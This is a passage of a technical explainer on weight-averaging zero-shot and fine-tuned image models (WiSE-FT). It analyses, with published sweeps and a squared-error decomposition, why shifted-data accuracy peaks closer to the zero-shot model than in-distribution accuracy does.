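# Why accuracy on shifted data peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy

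## The two models, the path between them and the two accuracies

Weight averaging combines two neural networks of the same design into one. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two networks of the same design have matching lists of weights, so averaging the lists entry by entry gives the weights of a third network. In image classification, the two networks can be a large pretrained model and a copy of it trained further on one dataset. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced this use of weight averaging as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. WiSE-FT was meant to address a problem with further training, which made the model more accurate on pictures like those in the dataset but often less accurate on pictures of the same kinds of object from other sources.

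The two models' weights can be averaged in any proportion. As the mixture moves from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned weights, accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted images usually rises and then falls, but the two accuracies tend to peak at different mixtures.

### Classifying without training on the task

Much of the research on this effect uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without a fixed list of categories. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 image-text pairs, and the model is trained to identify the N true pairs among the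 N × N possible ones. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

The model can nevertheless classify pictures without training on labelled examples from the task, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort pictures into 1,000 categories, we write a caption for each category, typically "A photo of a {label}" with the category's name filled in, and run the captions through the text encoder. For a new picture, the model computes the image vector, compares it with the 1,000 caption vectors and outputs the category with the highest similarity. The best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in this way. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network that was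 trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. The bare word "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 percentage points by averaging the vectors of 80 differently worded captions per category instead of using a single default caption.

It helps to write the procedure as a formula. Let g(x) be the vector for picture x, and let W be a matrix whose columns are the caption vectors, one per category. The scores for all categories are then

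f(x) = g(x)ᵀW

This is the form of an ordinary image classifier, in which an encoder extracts features and a final linear layer turns them into scores. The only difference is that the text encoder computes W from category names, whereas an ordinary classifier learns it from labelled pictures.

Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and adjusts its weights on labelled images from the task to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The two common variants are last-layer fine-tuning, which changes only W, and end-to-end fine-tuning, which changes all the weights in both W and the image encoder. Neither needs the text encoder, since W already exists.

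The learning rate used for fine-tuning can also change accuracy on shifted data much more than in-distribution accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted data. Two papers that use the same pretrained model may therefore be averaging it with quite different fine-tuned models.

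### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Write θ₀ for the full list of weights in the zero-shot model and θ₁ for the list in the fine-tuned model. The weight average is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the mix. As α goes from 0 to 1, θ(α) moves in a straight line in weight space from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned model. Trying another α requires another evaluation but no new training, so researchers can trace the whole curve with little compute. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to mathematical reasoning, instead uses a coefficient δ for the pretrained model's share, so δ = 1 − α.

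An older alternative, output averaging, runs both models on each picture and averages their scores, (1 − α)f(x, θ₀) + αf(x, θ₁). This takes two forward passes per picture, whereas weight averaging takes one.

If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, the two methods give identical results. Both models then share the encoder g and differ only in their matrices, W₀ and W₁, so

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

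The left side is the model with averaged weights, and the right side is the average of the two models' scores. The equality is exact for raw scores but does not carry over to averaged probabilities, because the softmax that converts scores into probabilities is not linear. Last-layer fine-tuning is useful for theory because anything proved about averaging two models' scores also applies to the model with averaged weights.

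The identity fails with end-to-end fine-tuning, because the layers of a network multiply one another. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, and output a·b·x returns x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a = b = 0, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

Real networks can fail in the same way, and whether they do depends largely on how much training they share. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error barrier between two networks, which is the highest error on the straight line between them minus the mean error of the two ends. Networks with a barrier close to zero are called linearly mode connected. When two copies of one randomly initialised network were trained on the same data in different random orders, the barrier reached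 the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network tested. The barrier vanished when the copies first shared enough training, which was 3% of training for a small network and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Pretraining can also serve as this shared training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from the same random weights. The two ends of the WiSE-FT path, a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, share all of pretraining, but there can still be a barrier between them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found such barriers after fine-tuning with a large learning rate, or on data where a superficial cue predicts the label perfectly. In language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization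 Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a small number of separate low-error regions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists shared early training as one of two settings in which straight-line connection is common, the other being a reordering of one network's units to match the other's.

### ImageNet and the five shifted test sets

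The central experiments fine-tune on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. In-distribution accuracy is then accuracy on ImageNet's held-out photographs. Shifted-data accuracy is accuracy on differently gathered or selected pictures of ImageNet categories, and Wortsman and colleagues report it mainly as the mean over five test sets.

- ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection process to obtain 10,000 new photographs, and existing models still lost 11 to 14 points.
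- ImageNet-R replaces photographs of objects with renditions. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, pieces of embroidery and the like from 200 ImageNet categories, whereas ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect photos only.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketch-like images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, matched it to ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.
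- ObjectNet removes the usual settings. For Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, paid workers photographed objects in their own homes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Of its 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains hard cases. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 categories, keeping only those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong.

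These datasets differ from ImageNet in quite different ways, and their mean accuracy hides much of that variation. In particular, the images in ImageNet-A were selected because networks trained on ImageNet misclassified them, so it should lower accuracy most for models that make the same mistakes as those networks.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Wortsman and colleagues measured for the best CLIP model. The last column gives results for the model whose weights are the equal average (α = 0.5) of the zero-shot and end-to-end fine-tuned models' weights.

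| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, last layer | Fine-tuned, end-to-end | Weight average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

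End-to-end fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points but lowers mean accuracy on the shifted sets by almost 5. The fine-tuned model is better than the zero-shot model by more than 6 points on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, and worse by more than 12 on ImageNet-A. Radford and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this when they fitted a new last layer to ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on seven shifted sets fell slightly. They raised the possibility that the gain came mainly from correlations peculiar to ImageNet, but wrote that they had no confident answer.

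### Two curves and their peaks

The last column of the table shows that the averaged model is, surprisingly, more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets. For comparison, one could use the fine-tuned model on a random share α of the pictures and the zero-shot model on the rest. The expected accuracy of this method follows a straight line between the two models' accuracies as α goes from 0 to 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the weight average did at least as well as this line at every α, on all six test sets. At α = 0.5, it is 5.4 points above the line on ImageNet and 5.9 points above it on the mean of the shifted sets.

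*Model soups*, by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, reports a similar pattern across the plane that passes through a zero-shot CLIP model and two fine-tuned versions of it. The error on that plane formed a basin, both for ImageNet and for the shifted sets, and none of the three models was at the bottom.

Both accuracies often peak somewhere between the two models, but the shifted-data peak usually comes at a smaller α. This matters little to someone who only wants a good classifier, since choosing the best α separately for each measure, instead of using 0.5, adds 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the shifted mean. The difference between the peaks is of interest mainly for what it may reveal about how fine-tuning changes a model. If fine-tuning has made the model worse on shifted data, a smaller share of the fine-tuned model seems likely to work best there. But the endpoint accuracies don't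 determine where a peak falls, because two curves with the same endpoints can peak at different values of α.

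## Where the two peaks lie in published sweeps

Finding the peaks requires measuring accuracy at many values of α. Wortsman and colleagues published the most detailed sweeps, testing α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They used two CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14@336, and for each model ran one sweep with end-to-end fine-tuning and one with last-layer fine-tuning. ViT-L/14@336 is the best CLIP model, and the previous section gives its accuracies at α = 0, 0.5 and 1.

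The table gives the α at which each accuracy is highest, with the accuracy in percent in brackets. Where it lists more than one α, their accuracies tie after rounding.

| Test set | ViT-L, end-to-end | ViT-B/16, end-to-end | ViT-L, last layer | ViT-B/16, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.60–0.70 (87.1) | 0.65–0.75 (82.6) | 0.80–0.95 (85.3) | 0.90 (80.0) |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.50 (79.5) | 0.70 (73.2) | 0.70 and 0.80 (76.9) | 0.80 (70.5) |
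| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.35–0.40 (65.0) | 0.40 (54.1) | 0.40–0.50 (63.0) | 0.35–0.45 (51.3) |
| ObjectNet | 0.25–0.30 (72.1) | 0.40 (57.7) | 0.30–0.50 (70.7) | 0.35–0.40 (55.5) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.25–0.35 (81.0) | 0.25–0.30 (54.6) | 0.50 (79.7) | 0.25 (51.8) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.20–0.30 (90.3) | 0.20–0.30 (80.1) | 0.35 (89.8) | 0.15–0.25 (78.4) |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 0.35 (77.4) | 0.40 (63.5) | 0.50 (75.9) | 0.35 (61.1) |

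Mean accuracy on the shifted sets peaks at a smaller α than ImageNet accuracy in all four sweeps. The two peaks are about 0.3 apart for both models with end-to-end fine-tuning, and somewhat further apart with last-layer fine-tuning. Four of the five individual shifted sets also peak at a smaller α than ImageNet in every sweep.

ImageNetV2 is the exception. For ViT-B/16 with end-to-end fine-tuning, it peaks at 0.70, in the middle of ImageNet's range, and for ViT-L with last-layer fine-tuning, both sets peak at 0.80. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, and end-to-end fine-tuning raises ViT-B/16's accuracy on it by 9 points. So a shift can lower a model's accuracy by many points without producing an early peak. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where end-to-end fine-tuning lowers accuracy the most, have some of the earliest peaks, roughly as expected if every curve were a parabola.

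In the last-layer sweeps, the averaged model beats the fine-tuned model on ImageNet by only 0.1 points, so the ImageNet peaks are hard to tell apart from the fine-tuned end of the path. The peaks on shifted data are much clearer, at 2.5 points above the zero-shot model for ViT-L and 2.7 points above it for ViT-B/16.

### How precisely we can locate a peak

Accuracy changes very little near its maximum. For ViT-L with end-to-end fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy stays at 87.0% or 87.1% from α = 0.55 to 0.75, so the exact location of the peak is not very informative. The next table therefore gives the values of α for which accuracy is within 0.3 points of the maximum.

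| Sweep | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, end-to-end | 0.50–0.85 | 0.25–0.45 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.60–0.85 | 0.30–0.45 |
| ViT-L, last layer | 0.70–1.00 | 0.35–0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | 0.75–1.00 | 0.30–0.50 |

The two ranges don't overlap in any of the sweeps, so flat peaks can't explain the difference between ImageNet and the shifted mean. They could explain the difference for ImageNetV2 alone. For ViT-L with end-to-end fine-tuning, ImageNetV2 accuracy is within 0.3 points of its maximum from 0.40 to 0.65, which overlaps considerably with ImageNet's range.

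The spacing of the grid adds a little uncertainty, because the true maximum of a curve with a single peak can lie up to one step on either side of the best value tested. A step of 0.05 is small compared with a distance of 0.3, but the coarser grids in some later papers are a limitation.

An accuracy p measured on n images has a sampling standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 0.15 percentage points for ImageNet (50,000 images), 0.4 for ImageNetV2 (10,000) and 0.45 for ImageNet-A (7,500). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Wortsman and colleagues plot exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) 95% intervals for selected models.

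These intervals overstate the uncertainty about where a peak lies, because every α is tested on the same pictures. The two models being compared are both right or both wrong on most pictures, and only the pictures that change between right and wrong add noise to the difference in accuracy. If a share c of the n pictures changes, the standard error of the difference is at most √(c/n). If 4% of the ImageNetV2 pictures changed between α = 0.5 and α = 0.7, the standard error would be 0.2 points, and ViT-L's lead of 0.4 points at α = 0.5 over α = 0.7 would be borderline. On ImageNet, ViT-L is 1.4 points better at α = 0.65 than at α = 0.35, which would be about ten standard errors even if 10% of the pictures changed.

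The sweeps also contain noise unrelated to the number of test pictures. Both sweeps for each CLIP model start from the same zero-shot model, so their accuracies at α = 0 should be identical, but for ViT-B/16 they differ by 0.8 points on ObjectNet and 0.7 on ImageNetV2. The discrepancy presumably comes from some detail of the evaluation and probably affects the height of a whole curve more than the location of its peak. Still, it is a reason to discount differences of a few tenths of a point between sweeps. Each sweep also uses only one fine-tuned model, so we can't calculate from the test pictures how much the peaks would move if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

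The peak of the mean also depends on which sets are included. With end-to-end fine-tuning, the mean over all five sets peaks at α = 0.35 for ViT-L and 0.40 for ViT-B/16. Without ImageNetV2, it peaks at 0.30 for both models. Sets with steep curves have the most influence. ViT-L loses 15.6 points on ImageNet-A between the peak and α = 1, but only 2.7 on ImageNetV2.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's categories, so part of the distance between their peaks and ImageNet's could come from the choice of categories rather than the change in the pictures. Wortsman and colleagues restrict ImageNet to the matching categories in their plots for these three sets, but the sweeps use all 1,000. ImageNet-Sketch also has all 1,000 categories, and it still peaks between 0.35 and 0.50 in every sweep, well before ImageNet, so the choice of categories can't be the whole explanation.

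### What the mismatch costs

A model with averaged weights has only one α, so it can't be at both peaks. The table shows how many percentage points each accuracy falls below its peak when α is chosen for the other measure, and when α = 0.5 throughout. Where several values of α tie for the ImageNet peak, the table uses one from the middle of the range.

| Sweep | ImageNet loss at the shifted peak | Shifted loss at the ImageNet peak | ImageNet loss at 0.5 | Shifted loss at 0.5 |
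|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, end-to-end | 1.4 (α = 0.35) | 1.9 (α = 0.65) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 2.1 (α = 0.40) | 2.9 (α = 0.70) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ViT-L, last layer | 1.6 (α = 0.50) | 1.5 (α = 0.85) | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | 3.6 (α = 0.35) | 2.8 (α = 0.90) | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 to anyone who knows nothing about the data the model will be used on. With end-to-end fine-tuning this works well because 0.5 lies between the two peaks, and both curves are still fairly flat there. The loss is larger on some individual sets, such as ImageNet-A (2.4 points for ViT-B/16) and ImageNet-R (1.4 points). With last-layer fine-tuning, 0.5 is a good choice for shifted data but a poor one for ImageNet. An α between about 0.6 and 0.7 gives a higher average of ImageNet accuracy and the shifted mean, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

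### Two plots and two meanings of "concave"

Many papers plot shifted-data accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, rather than plotting each against α as we have so far. Each α is then a point, and the sweep forms a curve from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned model. The shifted-data peak is the highest point on the curve, and the in-distribution peak is the point furthest to the right.

For ViT-L with end-to-end fine-tuning, increasing α up to 0.35 improves both ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the shifted datasets. From 0.35 to 0.60, ImageNet accuracy rises by 1.4 points and the shifted mean falls by 1.4. Beyond 0.70, both fall. The two accuracies therefore trade off only between their peaks, because anywhere else we could change α to improve one without hurting the other. If the peaks coincided, there would be no trade-off.

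The trade-off also worsens between 0.35 and 0.60. Going from 0.35 to 0.50 raises ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers the shifted mean by 0.5, whereas going from 0.50 to 0.60 raises ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowers the shifted mean by 0.9.

People describe both kinds of curve as concave, or bulging upwards, but the term means something different in each case. Accuracy is concave in α if the straight line between any two points of its curve never rises above the curve. Wortsman and colleagues reported a weaker property, that accuracy is never below the straight line between the two endpoints. A curve with two separate humps could have this weaker property, whereas a concave curve can have only one peak, though the peak may be flat.

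The published numbers support the stronger property for end-to-end fine-tuning. On ImageNet, each step of 0.05 from the zero-shot model adds less accuracy than the one before. For ViT-L, the first three steps add 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5 points. The gains shrink to zero near the peak and then turn into growing losses. The shifted mean follows the same pattern, and for both models the two curves are concave to within rounding error.

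If both accuracies are concave in α, the trade-off stretch on the second plot must bulge outwards too. For any two values of α on that stretch, the α halfway between them does at least as well as their average on both measures, so its point can't fall inside the straight line that joins theirs. But a curve that bulges outwards doesn't imply that the accuracies are concave in α, because the second plot doesn't show α. If we replaced α by α² in the averaging formula, the curve would stay the same, but both peaks would move to new values of α, and accuracy might no longer be concave in α. We therefore can't use the bulge to infer anything about the values of α at which the peaks occur.

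Wortsman and colleagues plot accuracy on logit-scaled axes, which place an accuracy p at log(p/(1 − p)) and so stretch the region near 100%. This scaling can change how much a curve appears to bend, but not which point is highest or furthest to the right.

### Peaks under output averaging

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) start from this mismatch in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. They argue that averaging two models does not solve the trade-off as long as the two accuracies peak at different mixing coefficients, and they propose giving each input its own weight. For ViT-B/16, they put the ImageNet peak at 0.5 and the shifted peak at 0.3. Both coefficients are clearly lower than in the WiSE-FT sweep of the same model.

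The reason is that these figures are for output averaging, specifically of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also ran a weight-averaging sweep, in which ImageNet accuracy peaks at 0.7 to 0.8 and mean accuracy under shift peaks at 0.4, in line with the earlier result. But they used the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 that Wortsman and colleagues had released, so this sweep isn't independent confirmation. Between the endpoints, the two sets of accuracies agree to within 0.1 points.

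The ImageNet peak is probably lower because of how averaged probabilities behave. If the fine-tuned model gives its preferred category a probability close to 1, that category has more than half of the averaged probability once α is clearly above 0.5, and it wins whatever the zero-shot model's answer is. The average should therefore switch fairly abruptly towards the fine-tuned model's answers around α = 0.5. The measured accuracies fit this, as the shifted mean falls by 3.5 points between α = 0.4 and 0.6, and then by only 4.4 more between 0.6 and 1.

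As a result, the output-averaging curves aren't concave. After the peak, accuracy falls faster at first and then more slowly. At α = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, ImageNet-A accuracy is below the straight line between the endpoints, by up to 0.8 points. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays on or above this line on all six test sets when weights are averaged, but this does not hold when probabilities are averaged.

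Zhu and colleagues also measure how much accuracy is lost to the mismatch, but their text and the caption of their main figure appear to disagree. According to the text, choosing the best α for shifted data lowers ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points, and choosing the best α for ImageNet lowers accuracy on shifted data by 1.6 points. The caption pairs 3.6 with shifted data and 1.6 with ImageNet. The full sweep supports the text. Output averaging gets 82.2% on ImageNet at α = 0.5 and 78.6% at 0.3, while the shifted mean is 60.2% at 0.5 and 61.8% at 0.3. With weight averaging, the larger loss is on shifted data. ImageNet accuracy is 2.0 points below its best at the shifted peak, and at α = 0.7 the shifted mean is 2.9 points below its best.

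In practice, accuracy is more likely to be lost on shifted data, because developers often have no labelled shifted data and usually choose α on validation data from the fine-tuning distribution. Zhu and colleagues chose α this way for their comparisons. Their weight-averaged ViT-B/16 therefore scores 60.6% on the shifted mean, although another model on the same path scores 63.5%.

Zhu and colleagues found the mismatch on a second task too. The model learns from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and the shifted data is STL-10, which shares nine of those categories. In-distribution accuracy peaks at α = 0.7 and shifted-data accuracy at 0.3. Choosing 0.7 lowers STL-10 accuracy by 2.0 points from its peak, and choosing 0.3 lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.7. They don't specify the kind of averaging for these figures, but their other results suggest output averaging. With α chosen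 on CIFAR-10 validation data, output averaging scores 96.6% on STL-10 and weight averaging 97.8%. Adding back the 2.0 points gives a peak of 98.6% for output averaging, just above the zero-shot model's 98.4%, but an implausible 99.8% for weight averaging. So the 0.4 gap between these peaks isn't directly comparable with the 0.3 gap in the WiSE-FT sweeps.

### Fashion and birds

Two sweeps from 2026 use other pretrained models and more specialised data. Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, fine-tuned SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, to find product photographs that match a text query. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for moving its image vectors away from those of the original. They measured recall at 10, which depends on how many relevant products appear among the first ten results. The in-distribution test uses held-out products from the training catalogue, and the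 main shifted test uses Fashion200k, a public collection for which a language model judged the relevance of the results.

On Fashion200k, recall peaks at an α between about 0.3 and 0.5. It is 26.1% for the original model, 28.6% at α = 0.4 and 24.8% for the fine-tuned model. On the training catalogue, recall for long queries rises steeply until α = 0.4. Xue and Xu describe the rest of the curve as a plateau, although recall is lower at α = 1 (76.8%) than at α = 0.4 (79.5%). The in-distribution peak could be at 0.4 or at some larger value, so this result is compatible with the usual order but is weak evidence for it. Xue and Xu also chose α = 0.4 using the test sets, so the recall figures at that value may be slightly too high.

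Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They tested it on CUB and on 348 other bird classes from NABirds. The NABirds test changes the categories as well as the pictures, so it is a different kind of shift from the ImageNet sets.

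They also used two tasks. In the first, the model matches a picture to a species name, much as in ordinary zero-shot classification. In the second, it matches the picture to a list of the bird's visible attributes, without the name. One fine-tuned model learned from species names only and the other from names and attributes. The table gives the best α for each combination, with the accuracy in percent.

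| Fine-tuned on | Task | CUB species | Held-out species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Match the name | 0.50 (91.5) | 0.25 (83.6) |
| Names | Match the attributes | 0.25 (36.6) | 0.50 (15.1) |
| Names and attributes | Match the name | 0.75 (91.5) | 0.25 (83.3) |
| Names and attributes | Match the attributes | 0.50 (41.7) | 0.50 (17.0) |

When classes are matched by name, accuracy on held-out species peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy does, as usual. When they are matched by attributes, the order reverses for the model that learned only names, and the two peaks coincide for the other model.

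Onda and colleagues tested α only in steps of 0.25 and fine-tuned each model once, so the peak positions are rough. The peak at 0.75 beats 0.50 by just 0.02 points, which is meaningless because two measurements of the same pretrained model differ by about 0.1. The differences behind the reversal are somewhat larger. On CUB, α = 0.25 beats 0.50 by 0.7 points, and on the held-out species 0.50 beats 0.25 by 0.5.

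The accuracy gaps between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models suggest a reason for the reversal. Fine-tuning on names alone lowered attribute matching by 3.2 points on CUB but by only 0.1 on the held-out species. The peak was closer to the zero-shot model on CUB, where fine-tuning had done more harm, even though CUB was the in-distribution data. Fine-tuning on both names and attributes improved attribute matching by 1.3 points on each set, and both curves peaked at the same α.

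## What fixes the position of a peak

The reversed order in one of the bird sweeps suggests that the position of a peak depends on the endpoint gap, which is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the zero-shot model's. But the gap alone doesn't determine the position. For output averaging and squared error, an exact formula shows that the position also depends on how much the two models' outputs differ.

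### The loss of an averaged output

Take one picture with correct output y, and let f₀ and f₁ be the outputs of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Their errors are e₀ = f₀ − y and e₁ = f₁ − y. Since the shares 1 − α and α add up to 1, the averaged output has the error (1 − α)e₀ + αe₁, and its square is

(1 − α)²e₀² + α²e₁² + 2α(1 − α)e₀e₁

To get rid of the product of the two errors, we can use 2e₀e₁ = e₀² + e₁² − (e₀ − e₁)². The coefficient of e₀² then becomes (1 − α)² + α(1 − α), which is just 1 − α. In the same way, the coefficient of e₁² becomes α, so the squared error is

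(1 − α)e₀² + αe₁² − α(1 − α)(e₀ − e₁)²

The correct output cancels in e₀ − e₁, which equals f₀ − f₁. Averaging over all the pictures in a distribution gives

L(α) = (1 − α)L₀ + αL₁ − α(1 − α)D

Here L₀ and L₁ are the mean squared errors of the two models, and D is their disagreement, the mean squared difference between their outputs. The same formula holds for a classifier. There, f₀ and f₁ are lists of probabilities, one per category, y is a list with 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest, and we sum the squares over the categories.

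Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this result for any number of networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the subtracted term the ambiguity, and the result is now called the ambiguity decomposition. The first two terms of L(α) form a straight line between the two models' losses. The ambiguity is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it lowers the loss by D/4.

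The slope of L(α) is L₁ − L₀ − (1 − 2α)D. Setting it to zero gives the best mixing coefficient:

α* = 1/2 + (L₀ − L₁)/(2D)

If the two models have the same loss, the best α is 0.5, however much they disagree. Otherwise, the endpoint gap moves the best α towards the better model. Suppose D is 0.20 both in distribution and on shifted data, and fine-tuning lowers the in-distribution loss from 0.34 to 0.24 but raises the shifted loss from 0.40 to 0.44. The best α is then 0.75 in distribution and 0.40 on shifted data. Doubling D would halve the distance of each from 0.5, to give 0.625 and 0.45.

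Disagreement also determines how much a poor choice of α raises the loss, since the formula can be rewritten as L(α) = L(α*) + D(α − α*)². When two models hardly disagree, the loss curve is nearly straight, and a small difference between their losses is enough to move the best α to one end.

One of the two models is best on its own when the gap between their losses is at least D. If L₀ − L₁ ≥ D, the formula gives α* ≥ 1, so the loss falls all the way along the path and the fine-tuned model is best. If L₁ − L₀ ≥ D, the zero-shot model is best. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that in larger groups of networks, too, a network's best weight can be zero because it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others.

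We can estimate disagreement from unlabelled pictures because it doesn't depend on the correct output, but we need labels to measure the endpoint gap. With only unlabelled pictures from a new source, we could therefore estimate how strongly the loss curve bends there, but not which side of the middle its lowest point is on.

### From squared error to accuracy

Accuracy doesn't follow the decomposition exactly. Each picture is scored as right or wrong, so a small change in α affects its score only if the top-ranked category changes. Accuracy over thousands of pictures still changes smoothly, but it needn't follow a parabola or even stay above the straight line. For the probability averages that Zhu and colleagues tested, squared error must follow the parabola exactly, but accuracy on ImageNet-A dips below the straight line.

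The position of a peak also depends on the scale of the scores. If we double all the fine-tuned model's scores, its accuracy stays the same, but it has more influence on the average, so a peak that was at α = 0.5 moves to 1/3. Multiplying the fine-tuned scores by s has the same effect as replacing α by αs/(1 − α + αs). Because this quantity always increases with α, using the same s on both datasets moves both peaks in the same direction and can't change their order.

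With these reservations, we can use the same shape as an approximation for accuracy. Let A₀ and A₁ be the accuracies of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and let B be the rise above the straight line at α = 0.5. The parabola through the three points is

A(α) = (1 − α)A₀ + αA₁ + 4Bα(1 − α)

and its peak is at

α* = 1/2 + (A₁ − A₀)/(8B)

So 4B takes the place of D, and the peak lies between the two models if the gap is smaller than 4B in either direction. We measure B from the accuracy curve, and it includes anything that makes the averaged model better or worse than the line, so it isn't strictly a measure of disagreement.

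### Testing the parabola on the published sweeps

The next table applies this formula to the CLIP sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues. We calculated the gaps, rises and predictions from the accuracies they published for α = 0, 0.5 and 1. Gaps and rises are in percentage points.

| Sweep | Test set | Gap, A₁ − A₀ | Rise, B | Predicted peak | Observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, end-to-end | ImageNet | +9.6 | 5.40 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.70 |
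| ViT-L, end-to-end | ImageNetV2 | +6.3 | 5.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ViT-L, end-to-end | Shifted mean | −4.7 | 5.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | ImageNet | +13.0 | 6.90 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | ImageNetV2 | +9.0 | 6.40 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | Shifted mean | −4.3 | 7.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ViT-L, last layer | ImageNet | +8.6 | 2.80 | 0.88 | 0.80–0.95 |
| ViT-L, last layer | Shifted mean | −0.8 | 2.90 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
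| ViT-B/16, last layer | ImageNet | +11.5 | 4.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | Shifted mean | −1.2 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Most predictions are within 0.05 of the observed peak. The formula also reproduces the exception from the last section, where ViT-B/16 peaks on ImageNetV2 at about the same α as on ImageNet. The largest error is 0.13, for ViT-L on ImageNetV2, but that curve is very flat near its peak. With end-to-end fine-tuning, all eight predictions for the other four shifted sets are within 0.08 of the observed peaks.

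The formula needs three accuracies from the same curve, so this is a test of the curves' shape and not a forecast. The test is still informative because a concave curve with ViT-L's three accuracies on the shifted mean (73.3%, 76.9% and 68.6%) could peak on either side of 0.5.

Wortsman and colleagues also ran sweeps with other pretrained models. ALIGN is an image-text model much like CLIP but trained on different data. ViT-H was trained on JFT-300M, a large set of labelled images without captions. To use it without fine-tuning, they matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to JFT categories by hand. BASIC-M and BASIC-L are image-text models that were fine-tuned on half of ImageNet's training images, still using a contrastive loss, which rewards matching images to the right texts. The same arithmetic gives the following results for end-to-end fine-tuning.

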